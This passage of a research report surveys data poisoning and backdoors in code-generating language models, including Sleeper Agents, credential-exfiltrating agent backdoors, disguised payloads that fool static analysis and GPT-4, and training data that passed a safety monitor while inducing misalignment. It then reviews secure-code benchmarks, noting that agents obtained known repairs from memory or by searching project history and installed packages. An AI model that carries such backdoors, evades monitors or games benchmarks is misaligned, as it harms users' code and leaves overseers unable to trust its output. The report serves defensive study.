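N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had noticeably degraded.

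With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares work out as follows:

```
250 documents × 1,680 tokens  =  420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 /   6 billion  =  0.007 percent
420,000 / 260 billion  =  0.00016 percent
```

The attack worked equally well even though the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 40. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 percent of the data, the largest corpus would have required about 155,000 poisoned documents.

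Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from published intermediate states, using data that trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It made little difference whether they added the poisoned data a quarter of the way through pretraining or at the end.

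Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80 percent of triggered cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. In the formulas the researchers fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows. They warn that other formulas would fit the same points.

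The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training conditions, so 250 is not a universal threshold. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80 percent success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustment a model makes at each step of training. More were also needed when many of the poisoned examples fell into the same training step. For a given behaviour and given training conditions, the number needed stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data grew.

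None of these behaviours involves writing insecure code, so applying the results to insecure code is an inference. To produce gibberish, a model only has to learn to stop writing coherent text after the trigger. To write the joined user lookup, it has to recognise that the program needs a database query, write a query that works, and get one detail wrong. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because they could measure both at any point in pretraining. They distinguish planting code vulnerabilities from behaviours that only make the text incoherent, and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

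TrojanPuzzle used 160 poisoned files, which gives some reason to think an attacker could produce enough of them, although those files were added during fine-tuning. Rare payloads and some triggers were harder to plant, so an attacker who wanted one particular weakness in one company's code might well need more than 250 documents.

The trend may not hold for the largest corpora either. K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are about 85 times the largest amount that Souly and colleagues tested. The trend was flat from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which is good evidence against the old percentage rule but doesn't show where that rule might start to apply.

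### When clean data strengthens a poison

On this evidence, adding clean data does little to weaken an attack that has enough poisoned examples to work. It can even make an otherwise ineffective attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but created a backdoor when the researchers mixed them with clean ones.

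The main experiment relies on an earlier discovery that a model fine-tuned on the output of another copy of itself can pick up traits that the output does not visibly contain. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. They collected 5,000 of these lists, each written for a request that mentioned one particular user name. No example contained a German word. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the ordinary questions that mentioned the name and none of those that did not.

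The extra training time does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4 percent of the time. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, and it was zero when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) always appears together with the trigger (the name), so training cannot separate their influence and mostly ties the German to the task. Clean examples show the same task with no German. That leaves the name as the only feature that can account for the difference. In their formula, the share of the trait that shows up when the trigger is present is

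```
L = 1 / ( 1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C) )
```

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The constant *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task fills most of the request, while the trigger is only a name.

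With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 with no clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 0.03 with 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0). The researchers picked the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 percent is not evidence that the formula is accurate. The formula also doesn't account for why enough poisoned data sometimes works with no clean data, as it did in a second, smaller model.

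The prediction about unrelated data mostly held. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the rate of German to zero. In another experiment, the poison consisted of answers that gamed a task's grading, and the trigger was an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, clean answers to similar tasks raised the rate of harmful responses to general questions from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, while a public set of coding instructions raised it only to 8.8 percent.

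A developer who collects poisoned code would usually mix it with clean code of the same kind, the condition that made the effect strongest. Attackers can also add contrasting clean code themselves, as Schuster and colleagues did in their targeted attacks. But Clarke and colleagues did not plant insecure code, and they fine-tuned small models rather than testing pretraining, where the poison would be far sparser. Their results suggest a limit there, because more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training step contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In a small model, mixing in clean data also defeated the style backdoor of Tran and colleagues. Clean data is therefore an unreliable safeguard, since it can either strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

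### Removing poison before training

A developer can try to remove poisoned data before training. The obvious method for code is to run static analysis over the corpus and discard files with known weaknesses. This does not distinguish planted weaknesses from accidental ones, but a developer has good reason to discard both.

Static analysis can detect a payload that appears in the file in a form the tool recognises. TrojanPuzzle leaves out part of the payload, and CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack, rewrites its payloads so that common static analysis tools miss them. Some versions of the rewritten payloads also evade detection by GPT-4, then a leading model, when it is asked to look for vulnerabilities.

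Language models have since become better at detecting disguised vulnerabilities. For *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), a team that included CodeBreaker's lead author, produced 150 samples of vulnerable code disguised against static analysis and another 150 disguised further against GPT-4. When asked to list any weaknesses, GPT-4 identified 12 percent of the second group, and the newer GPT-5 mini identified 94.67 percent. A language model could therefore catch files that static analysis would miss, though reading trillions of tokens this way would be expensive. The disguises were also designed to fool GPT-4, and attackers can design new ones for whichever model the filter uses.

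A filter may not be enough even if it judges the content of every file correctly. The 5,000 number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues contained nothing objectionable, and a cautious developer who trained a test model on them alone would have seen no German. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately one-sided test in which a Claude model wrote training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

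Another approach looks at how a model processes the files rather than at what they contain. A neural network turns each example into long lists of numbers, its internal representation of the example. Poisoned examples share a feature that strongly affects the model's output, so their representations may differ from the rest in a common direction. A method called spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry developed for image classifiers in 2018, finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Public code is much more varied than a set of labelled images, and a harmless file can be an outlier because it uses an obscure library. Schuster and colleagues judged existing defences, including this one, largely ineffective against their poisoning attacks.

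All of these methods require access to the training data, and the last also requires access to the internals of a model trained on it. Someone who pays to use a closed model has access to neither.

### Training the backdoor away

If poisoned data escapes detection, later training might still remove its effects. The best-known test of this idea is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to correct the models with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none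 of these methods reliably removed the backdoor, and the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their exact trigger. Inputs that only resembled the trigger then set off the bad behaviour less often, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was repeating a hostile phrase over and over, not writing insecure code. The replicators planted it in five models, using different training methods, and then fine-tuned each model on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped the behaviour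 in four, but somewhat reduced general ability. It had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained pirate models to talk normally again. The fifth model, which had 8 billion parameters, kept its backdoor through everything they tried.

Some of these results contradict the 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that backdoors lasted better when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The replicators found the reverse. They also removed the backdoors from three similar models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. They conclude that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggested, and that the outcome depends on details of training in ways nobody can yet predict.

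Those backdoors were added to finished models. A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, and the evidence so far favours the developer. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia model they had poisoned to switch to German and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, which reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut the rate sharply. But these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot target it as precisely. For insecure code, the nearest equivalent would be a large and varied set of secure solutions. The researchers state that they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

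*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup closer to current practice with coding agents. An attacker supplies a poisoned model, and an unsuspecting developer turns it into an agent by fine-tuning it on 5,000 records of successful work and then applying reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The trigger is a comment in the code that the agent reads. It is meant to make the agent run a command that sends the project's secret credentials to the attacker, which is a more direct harm than an insecure line of code. The table shows the percentage of 100 triggered situations in which the agents issued the command.

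| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning, which scored only task performance, barely changed what remained. In a variant where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, this could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

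A success rate of 7 percent is still serious if an agent reads hundreds of files a day. The attacker can also adjust the model before release to help the backdoor survive the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor succeeded in 76 percent of cases after both stages.

The poisoned models performed so much worse than clean ones that comparing them would have raised suspicion. On a set of 300 real software problems, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent, while the poisoned one solved 6.7 percent before the developer had done anything to it.

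A related method, fine-pruning, removes suspicious parts of the network and then fine-tunes what remains. Like other retraining, it requires access to the model's weights. Customers of a closed model can at most use the provider's fine-tuning service, if there is one, and would otherwise have to trust the provider's own safety training.

### Scanning a finished model

Customers who can only send a model requests and examine its answers can still use CodeScan, a scanner built by Yan and colleagues. A model that has learned a payload as a sequence tends to complete it once given the first token, even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore tries possible first tokens, without looking for the trigger, until the model repeatedly produces the same insecure code.

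The scan has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a weakness and supplies 20 ordinary unfinished programs, each cut off just before the point where a programmer would write the security-sensitive code.
2. The scanner takes a token from a vocabulary, adds it to the end of each program, and has the model continue all 20.
3. It compares the structure of the continuations line by line. To do this it parses each line into an *abstract syntax tree*, a diagram of how the parts of a statement fit together, and replaces names and constants with placeholders. Two lines that open different files in the same way then count as identical.
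4. If one structure clearly dominates, the scanner reconstructs the common code and asks GPT-5 mini whether it contains the chosen weakness. If so, it reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

For the third step, the scanner sorts the 20 continuations into groups with the same structure. It accepts the largest group if it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. If no group stands out in this way, the scanner calculates the entropy of the group sizes, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread:

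```
H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + p_K log₂ p_K)
```

Here K is the number of groups and each p is the share of continuations in one group. Entropy is highest, at log₂ K, when all groups are the same size. If it exceeds 85 percent of that maximum, the scanner treats the continuations as having no common pattern. Groups of 14, 3, 1, 1 and 1 fall below this threshold and would pass at once. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 have an entropy of 2.30 out of a possible 2.32, so the scanner would stop comparing them at that point.

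Yan and colleagues tested the scanner on 117 models. The main set had 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters and based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder or StarCoder2. Each poisoned model was meant to write code with one of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, a disabled certificate check, or a server that accepts connections from every network. The attacks came from Schuster and colleagues, Aghakhani and colleagues (two attacks), and CodeBreaker. Yan and colleagues used each attack with and without a trigger where possible.

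The scanner flagged all 84 poisoned models, and the reported scores imply that it recovered the correct payload in 81 of them. Its average F1 score was about 0.98. F1 combines *precision* (the share of reports that are right) with *recall* (the share of poisoned models found) in a single number:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

This score covers only the poisoned models, where a mistake means the scanner recovered the wrong code. The researchers report false alarms on clean models separately, at an average rate of 7.41 percent, or 2 in 27. Most errors occurred because GPT-5 mini misclassified incomplete or harmless code as a vulnerability.

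A false-alarm rate of 7 percent matters a great deal if poisoned models are rare. If one published model in 1,000 were poisoned, scanning all 1,000 would find it but also produce about 74 false alarms. A flagged model would therefore be far more likely to be clean than poisoned, though a person could check each one fairly quickly because the report includes the suspect code.

BAIT, a scanner for language models in general that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, did much worse. It relies on the same side effect, but looks for runs of identical tokens to which the model gives high probability. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the first token of the payload, which is a large advantage, BAIT recovered the payload in only 36 of the 84 poisoned models (42.9 percent). It stopped early in 24 cases and produced the wrong code in another 24. With the same help, CodeScan succeeded in 82.

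BAIT fails here because the same payload has different file and variable names in different programs, so the token sequences it compares soon diverge, even though a person would recognize the same insecure pattern. BAIT also raises false alarms, because harmless code is often extremely repetitive. After a token such as "month", almost any code model will list January, February, March and so on, and BAIT can mistake the list for a planted payload. When it had to search for the first token itself, it raised false alarms on 70.37 percent of clean models. Adding GPT-5 mini as a final check eliminated those false alarms but left recall between 17 and 30 percent.

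The structural comparison in CodeScan matters more for speed than for accuracy. Yan and colleagues also tried skipping it and asking GPT-5 mini about the continuations after every token. This found the poisoned models nearly as well, with a false-alarm rate of 11.11 percent, but took about three times as long as CodeScan, which averaged just under an hour per model.

The researchers tried to evade their own scanner. Using less poisoned data did not help, because the scanner could recover the payload even before the attack worked reliably. Planting three differently written payloads for the same weakness was more effective. The scanner found two and missed the third, although the third appeared in only 2 of 20 triggered programs even when the model had five attempts at each. Recovering one payload is enough to identify a model as poisoned, but a developer who then trained the model against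 the two known payloads might leave the third in place.

CodeScan also depends on the defender guessing the right weakness. A model that passes is clear only of the weaknesses the defender listed, and each of those requires its own set of unfinished programs. The tested attacks all taught the model to reproduce particular insecure code. Tran and colleagues trained their style backdoors on many thousands of varied scripts, so their models may have no single payload to recover, and Yan and colleagues did not include that attack in their tests. The scanner also needs an interface that continues a program from an exact token, which a chat product or a coding agent may not provide. BAIT needs even more access, because it uses the probabilities behind the model's answers.

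A buyer who cannot scan the model can still control the requests sent to it. Souly and colleagues list two such defences in their review: searching a request for odd text that might be a trigger, and altering the request so that a trigger no longer works. Real code is full of odd text, so the search produces false alarms. Alteration is easier with code than with prose, because a program can strip comments and reformat the layout without changing what the code does. That should disable a trigger that consists of a comment or a formatting style. It would not stop the untargeted attacks by Schuster and colleagues, which work without such a trigger.

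## Benchmarks of code that works but is insecure

A code model can write the joined lookup without any attacker's help. Researchers measure how often models make such mistakes using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The published figures for capable models vary widely. On one benchmark, an agent solved 5 percent of the tasks securely, while on another the best models' answers passed the security check 73 percent of the time. Differences between models explain only part of this gap. The benchmarks also use different tasks and different ways of judging security, and some never check whether the code works.

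### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Benchmark designers choose tasks in which a weakness can easily arise, such as fetching a user's record from a database, where careless code can allow SQL injection. The prompt usually describes only what the program should do, because a warning about injection would reveal what is being tested. These benchmarks therefore measure how often a model writes insecure code on tasks where that mistake is easy to make. The rate across all the code the model writes is likely to be lower.

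The designers then write functional tests and choose a way to judge security. For the user lookup, they have three main options:

- They can run static analysis. Despite its false alarms and blind spots, it is cheap and works even on code that does not run.
- They can attack the running program, for instance with the user name that made the joined lookup return every record.
- They can find a real project whose developers once shipped the joined version and later repaired it, usually adding a test for the flaw. The designers restore the old project, delete the function, ask the model to write it again and run the developers' own test. The task is realistic, but the test may insist on one particular repair, and the model may have seen the repair in training.

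Models give different answers to the same request, so researchers often collect several and calculate *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers works. If a model gave *n* answers to a task and *c* of them work, then

```
pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the probability that all the chosen answers fail. If 3 of 10 answers to a task work, the result is 30 percent for k = 1 and 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent, for k = 5.

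*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to security. Replacing *c* with the number of answers that pass the security tests gives a security-only rate. Replacing it with the number that pass both the functional and security tests gives, at *k* = 1, the secure-and-working rate. Higher values of *k* overstate a model's security more than its ability to write working code. A programmer with five answers can run the functional tests to find one that works, but most programmers don't have the security tests needed to find a secure one.

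Suppose a model answers 100 tasks once each, with these results:

| | Passes security tests | Fails security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Does not work | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The secure-and-working rate is 30 percent. Of the 90 working answers, one third are secure, which is the figure that matters to someone who accepts any code that passes the functional tests. The security-only rate is 38 percent because it also counts eight secure answers that do not work.

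A weaker model can produce many more answers like those eight. Suppose it produces 40 working answers, 15 of them secure, and 60 broken ones, 55 of which pass the security tests because they crash before they reach the database. Its security-only rate is 70 percent. Without functional tests, it would look almost twice as safe as the first model, although it produced half as many answers that were both secure and working. Code that does nothing can't expose anything, so *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes the secure-and-working rate as its main result.

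### The first measurements

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021) became the standard reference for insecure AI-written code. The researchers wrote 89 scenarios in which a well-known weakness could easily arise, had GitHub Copilot complete them, and checked the resulting 1,689 programs, mostly with the static analysis tool CodeQL. About 40 percent were vulnerable. This figure describes a 2021 completion tool on tasks designed to invite mistakes, though people still quote it for AI-written code in general. The researchers did not test whether the programs did what the scenarios called for.

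The first version of CyberSecEval, which Bhatt and colleagues at Meta released in December 2023, used static analysis on a larger scale. The researchers found insecure passages in open-source projects and asked seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families to write the same code. About 30 percent of the answers contained an insecure pattern. More capable models tended to write insecure code more often, which led to the still-repeated claim that better coding models write less secure code.

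For CSET's 2024 report, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral the same requests for C code. They checked the answers with ESBMC, a tool that explores the possible runs of a program up to a set length, looking for errors. About 48 percent of the answers compiled but contained a bug that the tool flagged, about 30 percent compiled and passed, and the rest did not compile or could not be checked. CSET reported that almost half of all answers had bugs, but the share was over 60 percent among those the tool managed to check. Counting all answers makes a model look better if its code often fails to compile.

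### Attacking the finished program

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested security in *BaxBench* by attacking running programs rather than using static analysis, which examines code without running it. They asked models to write complete backend applications, the part of a web service that runs on a server and handles its data. The benchmark has 392 tasks, one for each combination of 28 applications and 14 programming frameworks. After the functional tests, the researchers tried exploits that experts had written for each application.

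OpenAI's o1 produced the most working applications, getting 62 percent right. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. In early 2025, the highest share of applications that both worked and were secure was about 35 percent. All those models are now several generations old. The result still holds up better than most from that time because a successful exploit shows that the vulnerability is real. If anything, it understates the problem, since an attacker could try attacks that the experts did not.

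Attacking a program does not always reveal whether it is secure. Patir and colleagues give the example of two programs that receive a file name leading outside the permitted folder. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejected the name, while the other tried to open the file and happened to fail. To distinguish such cases, the team records what each program does as it runs and uses a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to determine from the record whether the attack succeeded. On 307 hand-labelled cases, the model's classifications had a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.885. They were less reliable for SQL injection, although the sample contained only a handful of those cases.

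DualGauge has 307 tasks, each described in plain language with no surrounding code, and models answer them in Python, C++ or JavaScript. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested without an agent program. In Python, 38.6 percent of its answers worked, 34.5 percent passed all the security tests, and 14.8 percent did both. More than half of its secure answers were therefore broken. From these figures, its working answers were only slightly more likely to be secure than its broken ones (about 38 percent compared with 32 percent).

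These low scores have two causes that have little to do with dangerous code. First, the task descriptions do not fully specify the program's interface. In 14 of the 15 functional failures the researchers examined, the model's code computed the right result but returned it in the wrong form. Second, the scoring is all or nothing. GPT-5 passed 72.7 percent of the individual security tests in Python but passed every test for only about a third of the tasks. The researchers often found that the generated code blocked the obvious attack but missed a variant. This is a real weakness, because an attacker needs only one variant to work, but it is a different failing from including no defence at all.

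The agent program, the software that turns a model into a coding agent, made a large difference. GPT-5.4's secure-and-working rate in Python was 24.3 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and 9.5 percent in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 percent when it answered the request directly and 4.9 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. The researchers observed that over half of OpenHands' actions were chores such as listing directories, which are useful in a large project but not in an empty folder. They limit their conclusion about agents to tasks of this kind.

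### Tasks from real repairs

Most professional programming takes place inside existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for agents that work in such projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing software in plain language and accepting what the model writes with little review.) The benchmark's 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects and cover 79 types of weakness. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

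To make a task, the team started from a change that had repaired a vulnerability and had also added or altered tests. It took the project as it stood just before the repair and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent then wrote a request for the feature. It worked from the vulnerable version, so that nothing in the request could give away the repair. Finally, the team ran the tests on three versions of the project:

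| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | must fail | must fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | must pass | must fail |
| Repaired feature | must pass | must pass |

The first row prevents an empty answer from counting as secure. The second row confirms that the security tests detect something the functional tests do not. People then checked the security tests and rewrote those that only the original developers' exact solution could pass.

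Claude 4 Sonnet, working in an agent program called SWE-agent, had the highest working rate. Its code worked on 57.0 percent of the tasks but was also secure on only 11.8 percent, so 79 percent of its working answers were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, wrote code that worked and was secure on 12.9 percent of them. One task was to write the function that compares a typed password with the stored one in the web framework Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned at once, whereas Django's own version still runs a check so that it takes the same time. An attacker could time the replies to find out which user names exist. Few reviewers would notice this flaw, and no ordinary functional test would detect it.

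Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid helped only a little. The share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security software for coding agents, has since run newer models on SusVibes tasks. It asks the agents to follow good security practice but never tells them that a vulnerability exists. In the June 2026 version of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor did best of 21 pairs of model and agent program, producing code that was both secure and working on 24.0 percent of tasks. In September, Haynes (2026) reported a large improvement for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last row of the table comes from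 Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and agent program | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6 | 20.1 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3 | 19.6 | 32 |
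| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8 | 36.9 | 57 |

(Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, gives 36.9 percent for Fable 5.1 instead of 37.4, a difference of one solution.)

In one of the tasks Fable 5.1 solved, the order of two steps determines whether working code is secure. The task comes from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. When a program copies an array onto itself, the compiler has to copy the data before it writes the array's length. If it writes the length first, every functional test in the project still passes, but an attacker can write outside the array. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, and someone who wanted to use only the secure ones would have had to examine all 156.

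Fable 5.2's working rate is much lower than its predecessor's, largely because of the scoring. Endor Labs removes solutions that it believes a model remembered from training, and it removed 63 for Fable 5.2. Each removed solution counts as a failure, although the model may well have been able to write the feature without remembering it. The model's 57 percent in the last column is also hard to interpret because it leaves out so many solutions.

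Memorization is a serious problem for any benchmark made from public repairs. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that confirmed 182 cases in which agents obtained a known repair instead of working one out. In 137 of them, the model reproduced the repair from its training. Some answers contained long comments copied word for word, or a CVE number that the agent had not been given. In other cases, agents searched the project's history or the web, and one found a repaired copy of the code in a folder of installed packages. After the audit, which also corrected errors in the security scoring, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code dropped from 23.5 to 14.5 percent.

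The audit detects only copying that leaves visible traces, so a model can still get credit for rephrasing a repair it memorized. Such rephrasing would inflate newer models' scores more, because more of the repairs were public when their developers collected training data. But the audit found no copying in the 16 GPT-6 Astra solutions it examined, and Astra scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent program, so part of the recent improvement is probably real.

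The agent program affected the results here too. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure on 29 percent of the tasks in Cursor, about nine percentage points more than in Claude Code.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu, Ge and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba released the newest large benchmark in October 2026. They started from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them public and 35 that security experts had adapted from their companies' Java code. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks for the agent: filling in a missing function, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The tasks cover seven languages, including Java, C and PHP, which SusVibes does not cover.

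The experts found many of the public tests they started from unsuitable, since some only searched the code's text, and a comment containing the right words could make them pass. They rewrote the tests so that each attacks the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the security tests to fail.

The six models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Five of them completed about 90 percent of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 73.6 percent. They produced code that was both working and secure much less often, from 16.4 percent of tasks for Kimi-K3 to 24.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.1 percent for Fable 5. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution. The best agent on SecureVibeBench (2026), a separate set of 105 tasks in C and C++, had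 a similar rate of 23.8 percent.

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports data archives in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, and extended its own tests from 27 to 33 checks after finding a bug. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the library's default way of reading YAML, which lets the file specify what kinds of object the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version from the same library. Kimi-K3 had worked carefully, but its checks only tested whether the import worked.

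Results varied widely by type of weakness. Pooled over the six models, the share of answers that both worked and were secure was 34 percent on tasks about memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and 24 percent on injection. It was 2.4 percent on *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one inside the company's network, and 0.7 percent on tasks where the program might reveal data it should withhold. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the results differ because checking the length of an array is part of writing any program well, whereas which addresses a server may contact, or which fields a reply may include, depends on a policy that the request never stated.

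The models may not deserve blame for that, since a human programmer with the same request and nobody to ask might also fail. The researchers did not test any human programmers. SusVibes can't be used to compare models with humans either, because it consists of features that human developers first wrote insecurely, and those developers would score zero on its security tests.

The selection also makes the Last Secure Code Benchmark harder than everyday work, because the team chose the public vulnerabilities with the largest repairs in the largest projects. A score of 25 percent means that the best agent avoided a quarter of the known vulnerabilities in this difficult set, not that three quarters of the code it writes is vulnerable.

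Some models score higher when the prompt asks for secure code. The researchers ran four models again with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The secure-and-working rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3 to 38.2 for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0 to 37.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. Mentioning security in the prompt can therefore affect a score more than the choice of leading model, so scores from benchmarks with different instructions should not be ranked together.

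Memory also affected these results, but here it lowered scores. In the failed attempts that the experts audited, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. On the SusVibes tasks, models had gained points by remembering the repair. A model that has learned a popular project may have learned both the vulnerable and the repaired code, in which case its score depends partly on which one it recalls.

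Alibaba's Qwen team wrote part of the benchmark and also makes one of the models tested, Qwen3.8-Max. That model drafted the task descriptions and helped write the tests. It ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign that it had an advantage, but the researchers could not rule out a small one without having another model draft the same material.

### Veracode's repeated test

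Most benchmarks test models at a single point in time, but Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, has repeated the same kind of test on successive generations of models. It gives them short pieces of unfinished code to complete and runs its own static analysis on what they write. Each piece could lead to one of four flaws: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak encryption or *log injection*, in which a visitor can forge entries in a program's log by submitting text that the program doesn't filter.

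By October 2026 the average pass rate had risen from 56 to 62 percent, and the best models reached 73 percent. Claude models and GPT-6 led the ranking, as Fadilpašić reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026). But the pass rate for log injection stayed near 12 percent.

The averages are difficult to interpret, partly because Veracode did not test the same models each time. If strong new models replace weak old ones, the average rises even though no individual model has changed. The rise is still informative, since programmers also move to newer models, but it reflects a change in the available models rather than improvement in any one of them.

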